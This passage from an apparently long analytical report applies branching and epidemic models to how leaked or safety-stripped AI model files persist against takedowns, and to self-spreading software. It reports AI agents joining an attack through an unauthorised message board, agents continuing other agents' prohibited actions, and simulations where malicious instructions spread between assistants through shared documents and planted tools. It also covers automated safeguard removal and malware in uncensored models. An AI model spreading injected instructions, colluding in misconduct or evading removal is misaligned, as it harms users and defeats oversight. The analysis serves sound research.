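which Menasché and colleagues multiply by B/(B − 1), a correction that matters only for small files. For a self-sustainability of 99.9%, they report that about 20 users are enough with 10 blocks and 29 with 1,000. The corrected formula gives 20.5 and 27.7. A hundred times as many blocks therefore requires only about nine more people.

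Larger files are also easier to sustain at a given level of demand, because they take longer to download, so more downloaders are online at once. A file that takes ten minutes to download needs about 4,200 new downloaders a day to keep an average of 29 online, while one that takes ten hours needs about 70.

Menasché and colleagues checked these results against BitTorrent simulations, with 21 runs for each arrival rate, and found close agreement. When one person a minute arrived to download a 16-block file, the members together held the whole file only about 10% of the time. At eight arrivals a minute, they hardly ever needed the publisher. But the largest simulated file was 51 MB (200 blocks), much smaller than most AI models. The simulations also assumed steady demand and a publisher who is always online, so they couldn't test these assumptions, which are the model's two most important.

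### When the publisher leaves

When a publisher is always online, a self-sustainability of 95% means that the swarm depends on the publisher 5% of the time, and any missing block soon returns. A leaked file may have no such publisher. The first time a block goes missing, the file can then become permanently unavailable, because nobody can complete it and become a new seeder.

For a leaked file, the average time until the first gap is therefore more useful than the share of time without a gap. If seeders are the only source of blocks, an unbroken stretch with at least one seeder lasts on average (exp(m) − 1) divided by the arrival rate, a standard result from queueing theory. The table uses an invented average seeding time of one week.

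| Average number of seeders (m) | Share of time with at least one seeder | Average time until the last one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 6 weeks |
| 4.6 | 99% | 5 months |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 2.8 years |

An availability of 95% sounds high, but without a publisher it would last only about six weeks on average.

Menasché and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many long-lived swarms have fairly stable arrivals over several months, but demand for a leaked model probably falls when a better one comes out. A popular file can then become hard to find quite suddenly. If m starts at 6.9 and arrivals halve every month, m is about 3.5 after one month and the chance that there is no seeder at a given moment is 3%. After two months, that chance is 18%.

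### Copies on disks

A swarm that has lost its last seeder can start again if someone still has the file on a disk. Stored copies don't have to be online at the same time, so fewer people need to keep paying attention to them. (A copy that makes no others for years can still matter, which epidemic models ignore.)

Suppose each holder independently has a 90% chance of deleting the file by a certain date. The probability that all n holders delete it is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 44 holders. So with 44 holders, there is a 99% chance that at least one copy survives, even though we would expect only four or five holders to keep it. If each holder has a 99% chance of deleting the file, it takes 459 holders to reach the same chance of survival.

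The surviving copy must also belong to someone willing to share it. If one holder in ten keeps the file and only one in a hundred of those would share it, each original holder has a one in 1,000 chance of doing both. It then takes about 4,600 original holders to have a 99% chance that at least one still has the file and would share it. That is a lot for a private leak but few for a popular open-weight model. If the 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b all went to different people, one month's downloads would leave about 3,000 willing holders at the same odds.

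### When copies disappear together

All these calculations assume that holders leave or delete the file independently. A court order, a policy change or a company's failure can remove many copies at once, and adding more copies in the same place does not protect against this.

Suppose all 44 copies are on one host, which has a 5% chance of deleting every copy by the date in question. The chance that no copy survives rises from about 1% to 6%, and it can't fall below 5% however many copies people add there. If 22 copies are on that host and 22 are on a second host with the same but independent risk, the chance that no copy survives is about 2%.

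GitHub, a site for program code, can remove many copies with one decision. A user can make a *fork*, a personal copy of someone else's repository that stays linked to the original. GitHub may apply a copyright notice to a whole network of linked repositories if there are more than 100 of them and the complainant says that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original. GitHub (2025) gave this reason for applying a notice from Anthropic to 438 repositories in March 2025.

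Much larger cases followed in late 2026. Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, describes a notice about four files in a program that unlocks paid features of a gaming app. GitHub applied it to the entire network of repositories, although the original stayed online without the four files. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) covers a notice about an unofficial attempt to run a video game on PCs. About a week later, GitHub disabled two more repositories and some 6,100 forks over the same game, according to 松本 (2026), in *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請*. One notice can thus remove thousands of forks on the same site as if they were a single copy.

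Systems meant to have no central point of failure can still have one. TorrentFreak's *Researchers Create Self-Replicating Seedbox in Quest for Decentralized Democracy* describes a university project whose software rents another server to seed files whenever supporters donate enough bitcoin. The researchers acknowledge that the software relies on GitHub for its code and on one company for its servers. That company could switch off all the servers, no matter how many the software rents.

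### The share of copies a takedown has to remove

Takedowns can aim to stop growth, and this doesn't require removing every copy. If each copy leads to R others on average, and the authorities remove a randomly chosen share c before they lead to any, the average falls to R(1 − c). This is below 1 when

c > 1 − 1/R.

At R = 1.5, removing more than a third of copies is enough to keep spread from sustaining itself. The share rises to more than half at R = 2 and more than 80% at R = 5. Epidemiologists use the same formula, 1 − 1/R, to calculate the share of a population that a perfect vaccine must cover.

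Removal usually comes too late to prevent all the copying. Let f be the share of its new copies that a copy has already led to by the time someone removes it. Removing it prevents only the rest, so the average becomes R(1 − c(1 − f)), and the condition becomes

c > (1 − 1/R)/(1 − f).

The table, which comes only from this formula, gives the share of copies that takedowns must exceed.

| R | Removed before any copying | After a quarter of the copying | After half of the copying |
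|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | not possible |
| 5 | 80% | not possible | not possible |

Once f reaches 1/R, even removing every copy can't bring the average below 1. Whether a takedown comes soon enough depends on how fast people copy the file. Three days is early if people usually pass a file on after a month, but far too late if they do so within an hour.

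The takedown procedure causes some of the delay. Under GitHub's policy, users can in some cases make changes before the company disables their content. In March 2025 Anthropic had to revise one of its notices at GitHub's request. Users were actively forking the repository by the time the revised notice arrived, so GitHub (2025) applied it to all 15 repositories in the network.

The formula also assumes that copies are removed at random. If sharing is as uneven as k = 0.1, about a tenth of holders cause about 80% of the spread. Removing those holders' copies early would lower an R of 1.5 to about 0.3, whereas removing a random tenth would lower it only to 1.35. The copies that spread most are often the easiest to find, since a download page has to be visible to attract downloads.

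Removing a popular page may achieve less than the formula implies, because people who wanted the file may get it from another page. Suppose ten pages each serve 100 people a week and the authorities close nine. If everyone finds the remaining page, it will serve 1,000 people a week, as many as all ten did before. The formula holds only if the people a removed copy would have served don't get the file from another copy.

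Takedowns that fall short of the threshold can still help while a leak is small. At R = 2 with Poisson sharing, the chance that three initial copies all die out is less than 1%. If the authorities remove a random quarter of all copies before they lead to others, R falls only to 1.5, but that chance rises to about 18%.

A file can stay available even after takedowns stop its spread. Suppose a swarm has 14 seeders on average, and takedowns remove half of them as soon as they appear. The remaining seven are enough for a self-sustainability of more than 99.9%. Removing half of all copies might therefore stop the spread of a file with an R just under 2 but make almost no difference to someone looking for it.

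### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta meant only approved researchers to have its LLaMA models, but someone posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package on 4chan, an anonymous forum. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. Vice quotes a notice that described one GitHub repository as an "unauthorized distribution". The repository went offline, and Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

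Removing the GitHub copy took away one place to download the model but did not affect the swarm, which has no operator who could delete the file.

The package contained models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the total would be about 236 GB, or about 14,000 blocks of 16 MiB (about 17 MB) each. If downloaders left as soon as they finished, the formula implies that about 33 people would need to be online at a time to keep the file available 99.9% of the time. At 5 MB per second, the download would take 13 hours, so keeping 33 people online would take about 60 new downloaders a day. If everyone instead seeded the file for a week afterwards, one new downloader a day would be enough. These figures extrapolate far beyond the simulations, since the package was more than 4,000 times the size of the largest file simulated.

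Nobody appears to have published how many people seeded LLaMA over time, so we can't compare the leak with either figure. Meta also published the weights of later versions itself, which gave people less reason to keep the old file available. The leak is good evidence that takedown requests to websites didn't undo the initial release, but we can learn little from it about how many holders were needed to keep the file available.

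### The Claude Code leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. The code was for the program around the model and contained no weights. PiunikaWeb (2026) says that a new version of the package included a file of roughly 60 MB from which anyone could reconstruct the code. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) reports that the leak contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines, and that the post revealing it got more than 30 million views. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported the same day that copies were on GitHub within hours.

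GitHub received a takedown notice that evening and disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic had not meant to target most of them. The repository named in the notice belonged to the same fork network as Anthropic's own public repository, so the notice also affected people who had only copied material that Anthropic had published on purpose. According to *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*, a report published on a French site for developers, Anthropic withdrew the request for all but one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2% of those disabled.

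Several later accounts misstate what the number counts. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports repositories as notices. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports them as clones of the leaked tool, and Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, also refers to over 8,000 copies. An estimate of the spread based on these accounts could be wrong by a factor of more than 80.

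Even a correct count of repositories might include fakes. *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes malicious repositories disguised as the leaked code.

The 96 forks don't give an R either, because they could all be direct copies of one popular page. GitHub records which repository each fork came from, so researchers could check this for forks, but not for private downloads.

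The leak does show how little time there may be for a takedown to work. The notice reached GitHub on the day of the leak, but Freire reports that before GitHub could process the requests, a developer had used an AI tool to translate the whole program into another programming language. The translation gained 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) in a day and was still online two weeks later, so f was already large after a few hours. Copies of the original code also remained on GitHub and appeared on Codeberg, a site based in Germany, where US copyright procedure doesn't directly apply.

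This code is a 60 MB file that takes seconds to copy, whereas the weights of a large model take hours and a lot of disk space, so a same-day takedown of weights might prevent more of the copying. Translating a program has no exact equivalent for weights, but redistributors already publish compressed versions of models, which a search for files identical to the original would miss.

### Volunteer archives of open models

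In late 2026, volunteers were using BitTorrent to preserve open-weight models in case their usual hosts removed them. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, examined the public catalogue of one members-only archive. At the end of November, the catalogue listed 33 models totalling about 936 GB, including 23 with their safeguards removed. All the files matched the originals on Hugging Face. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, mentions two similar projects.

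The archive rewards members with credit for seeding, and gives four times the base rate for a model with only one remaining copy. In the mathematical model of Menasché and colleagues, seeders leave without regard to how many others there are, so it doesn't account for such a reward. Suppose a file averages three seeders and would normally have none 5% of the time. If the last remaining seeder stayed four times as long as usual, that would fall to about 1.3%. Nobody has checked whether the extra credit has this effect.

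The archive also counts each member as one copy, even if that member runs several machines. This makes sense because a member who loses interest may switch off all the machines at once.

A members-only archive depends on one site to put its members in touch. In case that site closes, its operators publish enough information about each file for someone else to rebuild the same swarm. This works only if members keep their copies and find one another again. Alvy expects the archives as a whole to survive even if some of the sites fail. That is plausible if the archives have different members and legal risks, but all three could fail together if the same few enthusiasts supply them.

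This hasn't been tested yet, because Park found that all 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face with no access restrictions, so anyone could get the models without the archive. The public catalogue doesn't list how many copies of each model exist, and Park couldn't verify any seeding. If Hugging Face removed one of the models, m would depend on how many members kept seeding it and for how long.

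## What the copying of published models shows

For many of the models on its site, Hugging Face shows when they appeared and which other model they are based on. No comparable records exist for leaked models, so these are probably the best evidence of how people copy and alter model files, though they don't cover private sharing.

### Safety-stripped models and their repackaged versions

In a September 2026 study, 10a Labs traced safety-stripped models on Hugging Face. The researchers searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 *repositories* (pages that each hold one published model or dataset). GPT-5, an AI model, sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest were the 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed versions mentioned earlier, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets.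 Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

A compressed version stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on an ordinary computer. There were 8,164 repackagings of 3,471 originals, an average of 2.35 per original, which 10a Labs round to 2.4. The average was much higher for one producer, whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed versions by other people, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about 1.9.

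A few accounts make most of the compressed versions, although the originals come from at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom published a single model. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, and the largest of them made 36%. That account runs a partly automated service and takes requests, with about 3,000 discussion threads so far. Without its 2,905 versions, and if nobody else had made them, the average number of compressed versions per original would have been 1.5 instead of 2.4. Branching models treat each copy's offspring as the result of many separate decisions, but here a single account was responsible for more than a third of the offspring.

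### Before and after an automated tool

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards took some knowledge of how the model worked internally. Weidmann's tool, Heretic, automates a method called *abliteration*, which weakens the internal patterns that lead a model to refuse. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*, Heretic tries many settings and looks for those that reduce refusals while preserving the model's other abilities.

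According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Heretic may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other originals still appeared at about 155 a month, well above the average of 89 a month in the 22 months before the release. Production may already have been rising before the release, which the average would hide. Some of the 155 may also come from Heretic, because 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made.

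Stripped versions now appear sooner as well. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* cites figures from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, showing that a stripped version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024 and now takes fewer than three. The average understates the recent delay if it leaves out new models that nobody has stripped yet. A shorter delay leaves less time to respond but doesn't by itself raise R.

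Most new originals are probably outside arrivals, because someone who strips a newly released model usually starts from the developer's own file rather than from another stripped model. Production could therefore nearly quadruple without any change in R for stripped files. The idea of stripping models may well have spread from person to person, but that is a separate chain with its own R.

### Why 2.4 is not the reproduction number

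The average of 2.4 covers only originals, so it would mean lasting growth only if people also repackaged the repackaged versions at a similar rate. 10a Labs doesn't show that this happens.

There is some reason to think that compressed versions of a model rarely lead to other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It found that compressed versions are far less likely to lead to other models than *fine-tuned* versions, which someone has trained further. For example, an IBM model had 18 direct descendants, 13 compressed and five fine-tuned. The other 128 models in the family all descend from two of the fine-tuned ones, and none from the compressed ones.

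Suppose that compressed versions never lead to further models, and that each original leads to an average of x new originals and 2.35 compressed versions. A hundred originals then lead to 100x originals and 235 compressed versions, and the next generation has 100x² originals and 235x compressed versions. Both numbers are multiplied by x each generation, so R is x. The 2.35 affects only the number of compressed versions. If x were 0.1 (an invented value), the hundred originals would lead to about 11 more originals and about 261 compressed versions in total before the spread stopped.

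To find x, researchers would need to know how often someone makes a new safety-stripped model from an existing one. 10a Labs doesn't report that rate.

### The average over a finished tree

Averaging over all the files, not just the originals, can't reveal growth either, for the same reason as with the eight holders of the leaked file. In a collection with s starting points and N members in total, the average number of children per member is

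(N − s)/N = 1 − s/N.

If we count the 3,471 originals as starting points, N is 11,635 and the average is 0.70. The formula gives a value below 1 for a tree of any shape, so this average is not evidence that R is 0.70.

Very different histories give the same 0.70:

| Generation | Files if people repackage only originals | Files if every file leads to 0.70 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (originals) | 3,471 | 3,471 |
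| 1 | 8,164 | 2,436 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,709 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,199 |
| Later | 0 | 2,820 |

The totals alone don't show which files people repackage. If they repackage only originals, R is zero after the first step, but if every file leads to an average of 0.70 others, R is 0.70.

The average number of children per file is below 1 even when the number of files grows fast. If every file leads to exactly two others, one original becomes 2,047 files after ten generations. The average is then 2,046/2,047, or 0.9995, although R is 2. It is lower than R because half of the files belong to the latest generation and have not had time to lead to any others.

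(Merged models have several parents, so the formula doesn't hold for a collection that includes them, unless researchers count only one parent for each.)

### Counting by generation

Comparing one generation with the next avoids this problem, because nothing forces the result to be below 1. The data of Laufer and colleagues allow a rough version for fine-tuned models. They counted 191,072 links from a model to one fine-tuned from it, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. In a tree, exactly one chain of two links ends at each model that is at least two steps from the start, and the same holds for three. Subtracting gives the number of models at each distance:

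| Steps from the start | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150,150 |
| 2 | 29,957 |
| 3 or more | 10,965 |

The models one step from the start therefore led to an average of 0.20 further models each. Those two steps away led to an average of at most 0.37 each, since the 10,965 include some models more than three steps away. Both averages are well below 1. But the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings (other models fine-tuned from the same parent), so most fine-tuning starts from a few very popular models, much like a broadcast.

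These ratios come from a single snapshot and are probably too low. Many of the models were new and had not had time to lead to others. Some makers don't record which model they started from, and others may name the original when they used a later version, which makes successive models look as if they were all built directly on the original. Fine-tuning changes a model, so these ratios describe how people build on models, not how often they pass on exact copies.

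When Laufer and colleagues calculated structural virality for whole families, including compressed and merged models, many families scored low, as broadcasts do. But some models were nearly 40 generations from their family's original model. A chain that long could involve fewer than 40 people, because one developer can publish many versions in sequence, each made from the last.

The ten largest model families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Laufer and colleagues compare this to the way innovations spread through networks. But publicity can produce the same shape without imitation, as it can with sales of new products.

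Researchers could better estimate R for safety-stripped models by following files from the day they were published. They could take every compressed version published in one month and count, six months later, how many new versions people had made directly from each. They would have to include files that nobody had copied, and save regular snapshots so that deleted files stayed in the count. In an invented example, if 1,000 compressed versions published in January had led to 30 new versions by July, the average would be 0.03 over six months. The counts for individual files would also help researchers estimate the dispersion k. Researchers would have to repeat the process for new originals and combine the results, because originals and compressed versions lead to different numbers of copies.

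### Downloads, repositories and users

The number of repositories is a poor measure of how many people use a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. A thousand new repositories might therefore add almost nothing to the number of copies people hold.

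Downloads don't equal users either. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that automated tests and repeated requests inflate Hugging Face's public count. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it for all its staff adds only one download. Longpre and colleagues reduce the inflation by counting at most one download per user per day, though someone whose software fetches a model every day for a month still counts 30 times.

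Longpre and colleagues also attribute 7% of downloads among 2,875 of the most popular models to models that people had altered at least twice. But their figures for the second round of alteration add up to 16%, with further pretraining accounting for 7% of downloads, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning for 5% and ordinary fine-tuning for 4%. One model may count under several methods, or the overall 7% may refer only to later rounds. Even if the share is 16%, at least five downloads in six were of models that people had altered no more than once.

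These shares show which versions people want, not how the files reach them. A model may have been altered three times in succession, but someone who downloads it still gets it directly from Hugging Face, so the file has been transferred only once.

By late November 2026, Weidmann's figure for models made with Heretic was more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a German summary of a report by the technology site heise. Taken at face value, this is almost eight times the 13 million he had given the Financial Times in May. Both figures are his own, and neither shows how many people downloaded the models or whether any of them passed the files on.

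Downloads also vary widely between models. A June 2026 listing on Hugging Face shows about 437,000 downloads for one safety-stripped model and about 5,000 for another.

Counts of repositories have risen too. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, gives more than 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024. The higher counts cited earlier suggest further growth but don't measure it, because the searches differ. 10a Labs also cite a 2025 study that profiled 8,608 safety-stripped models and another that identified about 11,000. The larger totals may include many compressed versions of the same few models. Lambert and Brand exclude such versions when they count derived models. Excluding them from the 11,635 originals and compressed versions that 10a Labs found would remove 70% of the total.

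A security researcher scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five "uncensored" models, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary of the findings. One account published two of them in mid-November 2026 with the malware inactive, then activated it with an update about ten days later. So a page that held a harmless file when researchers counted it may hold a dangerous one later.

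### Removals on Hugging Face

In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. One model is less than 0.02% of the more than 6,500 labelled models on the site in July. The takedown condition requires removing more than 9% even at an R of 1.1. Nobody appears to have published how many such models the site removes in total, so this comparison covers only the reported removal.

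A much larger loss came after 10a Labs collected its data. The account Triangle104, which had made 936 compressed versions, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the site or the account's owner removed them.

They say that the 936 versions persist as copies elsewhere, but they don't say how many copies there are. People who downloaded the files presumably still have some of them. Other redistributors may also have compressed the same originals, which would leave equivalent files on the site even if no exact copies remain there. To find out, someone would have to search for an exact copy of each of the 936, another compressed version of the same original, and the original itself.

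A rough calculation suggests that most originals still had a compressed version. Losing 936 of the 8,164 compressed versions lowers the average from 2.35 to 2.08 per original. If compressed versions follow a Poisson distribution across originals, and the lost ones were a random selection, about 100 of the 3,471 originals lost their last compressed version. Most of these originals may still be available, and anyone with the right software could compress them again. If all three of the largest accounts had disappeared, about 780 originals, or 22%, would have lost their last compressed version by the same calculation. The real numbers could be quite different, because many accounts redistribute popular models, while only one may redistribute an obscure model.

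Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so any model that disappeared earlier is missing from their whole history. A study of removals that relied on such data would overestimate how long models stay public.

### Does redistribution make the supply durable?

10a Labs argue that safety-stripped models persist because people redistribute them. If a producer's page disappears, compressed versions remain under other accounts, in other formats, and on other services such as Ollama's model library. This argument is convincing for popular models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a safety-stripped model that people then republished 73 times. Removing the company's own page would leave dozens of others.

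But all 8,164 compressed versions in the study were on Hugging Face, the only site where the researchers counted models, so Hugging Face could remove them all. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point of the supply because so few accounts do most of it.

Ollama offers safety-stripped models some protection against removal by Hugging Face, but mainly those that are popular on Ollama. Among 1,643 applications that use such models, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. About 30% of the applications use one family of models, Dolphin, largely because it is easy to install through Ollama. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply of models. An application maker needs only one model that is easy to install, so removing thousands of rarely used repositories would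 affect few applications, while removing Dolphin from Ollama could disrupt hundreds.

The supply could also recover if no copies survived. At 338 originals a month, producers would need only about ten months to publish as many as 10a Labs found in total, provided they still had unaltered models and somewhere to publish. The unaltered models come from many developers, with 57% of the safety-stripped repositories descending from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Producers' ability to start again may matter more to the long-term supply than redistribution, particularly now that stripping a new model takes so little skill.

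Remaking models depends on tools, and Heretic has lost its maintainer. Weidmann died in late November 2026, and DonanımHaber reports that he had archived the project the day before he was found dead. He named no successor and suggested that users decide together how to continue. People who have the program can still run it, but without updates it may not work on newly designed models. Earlier that year, he told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if sites began removing abliterated models, WXXI News reports.

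Licence terms seem to be a weak barrier to republishing. Laufer and colleagues found that in about 15% of the parent–child pairs they compared, the child model had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.

Removing one producer's page is therefore unlikely to make a popular safety-stripped model hard to find. If Hugging Face removed all such models at once, their availability would depend on Ollama, smaller sites and people willing to share copies they had saved. None of these studies measured how many people would share their copies.

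## Programs and agents that copy themselves

The branching model fits self-copying software better than it fits people sharing files, because the software spreads without anyone deciding to pass it on and each copy usually has one parent. Researchers who run such software on isolated machines can log which copy made which and count each copy's successors directly, which nobody can do for a leaked model file.

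### From computer viruses to worms

In *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*, Kephart and White (1991) adapted epidemic models to computer viruses. In their model, infected computers pass a virus to the computers they share programs with, while users find and remove it. The virus can spread widely only if it reaches new computers faster than users clean infected ones, meaning R is above 1. Kephart and White concluded that an imperfect defence can still prevent an epidemic if it keeps R below 1.

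A *worm* copies itself from machine to machine over a network. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 servers in less than 14 hours. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimated that each infected server at first infected 1.8 others an hour, so the total doubled about every 23 minutes. Growth slowed as the worm ran out of vulnerable servers. The spread stopped at midnight UTC because the worm's code was written to end it then.

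The figure of 1.8 is a rate per hour, so R is 1.8 times the number of hours a server stays infected. Administrators would have needed to clean servers within 33 minutes on average to keep R below 1. If they had taken two days, R would have started at about 86, and patching would have prevented growth only if it had covered about 99% of the vulnerable servers in advance.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that patching works against such worms because they can exploit only the flaws their makers chose beforehand. A worm that can work out a new attack for each machine would have more potential targets, and a single patch would lower its R much less.

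### Networks with almost no threshold

Code Red tried internet addresses at random, so it didn't matter much which machines were in regular contact. It matters a lot for a virus that travels by email or in shared files. Such a virus tends to reach well-connected machines early, because more links lead to them, and it can then leave by many routes. If T is the chance that the virus crosses any one link, and d is a machine's number of contacts, then in a large random network

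R = T × (average of d(d − 1)) / (average of d).

(This is Watts's cascade condition with T in place of the share of vulnerable people.)

If every machine has six contacts, R is 5T, so the virus keeps spreading only if T is above 20%. If instead 99% of machines have three contacts and 1% have 300, the average is still about six, but R is about 151T, so a T of 0.7% is enough.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, studied networks where machines vary so much in their number of contacts that the average of d² keeps rising as the network grows. The threshold then approaches zero, and almost any virus can persist, although a weak one infects only a tiny share of machines at a time.

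This result requires a vast network with no upper limit on a machine's contacts. A finite network always has some threshold, even if it is very low. The result also assumes that each link is equally likely to pass on the virus, however many links a machine has. That is doubtful for a person who receives hundreds of documents and reads ten. Finally, the best-connected machines must be unprotected. In the example, protecting the 1% of machines with 300 contacts would reduce R to about T, which can't exceed 1.

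### Assistants that exchange documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, the September 2026 simulation mentioned earlier, measured R and k among AI agents. Each simulated person had an AI assistant with its own memory. The assistants couldn't contact one another, so malicious instructions could spread only if one assistant wrote them into a document that another later read. The largest tests had 30 assistants, all using the same AI model, and began with three infected documents. The researchers ran three of these tests for each of four models.

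| Model | R, infected by step 15 (number of assistants) | R, infected in steps 16–30 | k | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 (19) | 0.94 | over 1,000 | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 (30) | 0.57 | 1.18 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 (29) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 (25) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 77–97% |

Across all four models, the early R was 1.66 and k was 0.79. Of the assistants infected in the first 30 steps, 43% infected no one, and the fifth that infected the most others caused 62% of the group's onward infections. Among all infected assistants, the figures were 53% and 69%, partly because those infected late had little time to infect others. Transmission was uneven, but much less so than in the earlier examples, where k was 0.1. Each assistant had only three to nine sharing partners, so the network had no hubs of the kind that remove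 the threshold.

The estimates are rough. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.12. The researchers also inferred who infected whom from the last suspect document each assistant had read.

The extinction formula also fits these tests poorly. With each model's early R and k, it gives a 17% to 35% chance that three initial infections all die out. All 12 tests produced an outbreak, which would have a chance of about 2% under the formula. One likely reason is that the measured values are lower than they would be in a large population, since even assistants infected early soon ran out of others to infect.

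Infected documents also stay in circulation. One document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps. In another test, a chain caused no new infections for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. In a branching process, that chain would have ended, but here it could restart, much as a BitTorrent swarm can if someone still has the file.

R could easily be lower outside the simulation. The researchers wrote the tasks that determined who read what, and they refined the malicious instructions for each model over 109 to 4,002 trial runs. They gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost, so the table includes only models for which the search succeeded. The main tests also relied on an outside service that kept the copied instructions intact. In a separate test without that service, infected assistants left the instructions out of 32% of the documents they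 wrote at the first step and about 65% at the next two.

### When copies compete with one another

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, applied a branching model to coding agents that write small tools, save them in a library and use them as examples when writing new ones. They planted eight malicious tools among 232 harmless ones and counted how often the agents saved new tools containing the malicious code. In their model, R is the product of three numbers:

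- how many times per round an agent is shown a given malicious tool as an example
- the chance that it then copies the malicious code
- the share of new tools that remain in the library for the next round.

A malicious tool dies out if R is below 1. R is the number of times agents see the tool each round, multiplied by the fraction of those times they copy it and the fraction of new copies that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents see the tool four times a round and copy it half the time, and that 40% of new copies remain. R is then 0.8. If the tool were useful for twice as many tasks, agents would see it twice as often and R would be 1.6, even if they still copied it only half the time.

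Wu and colleagues tested persistence by removing the planted tools after the first round and running five more rounds. By the end, agents using the model Qwen3 were saving malicious code in 68% of tasks. The share rose slightly to 29% with Gemma4, held steady with Devstral, and fell slowly with GPT-OSS. It dropped to the baseline immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax.

The branching model had predicted that the code would sustain itself with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied malicious code in 67% of exposures, compared with 60% for Gemma4. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote specialised tools that suited few later tasks, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these tools crowded one another out. Branching models assume that one copy's success doesn't affect another's, so when copies compete, an R measured on a single copy is too high.

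Wu and colleagues also report a sharp transition for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as they replaced more of the library each round. The share of tasks with malicious code didn't grow when they replaced 25%, levelled off at about 53% with half replaced, and reached 60% and was still rising with 75% replaced. They describe this as a shift towards a self-sustaining worm. However, the 53% seems to depend on outside supply, like the 125 fraud cases a month in the earlier example. It matches the level in tests where the planted tools stayed in the library, and at the same replacement rate, the spread collapsed once those tools were gone.

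*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* uses a similar product for bad behaviour: the number of other agents that a misbehaving agent reaches before someone stops it or it corrects itself, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the behaviour. In tests of four AI systems, agents took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% of cases when they had to continue another agent's half-finished misconduct. If the 40 to 95% range reflected true adoption rates, R would pass 1 once a misbehaving agent reached between about 1.1 and 2.5 others on average. But the researchers warn that a one-step test can't measure R, because it doesn't show whether the second agent would influence a third.

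Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents may have learned of the board from one another, from material they had all received, or independently, so the reproduction number (R) can't be calculated from these counts.

### Copying a whole model to another machine

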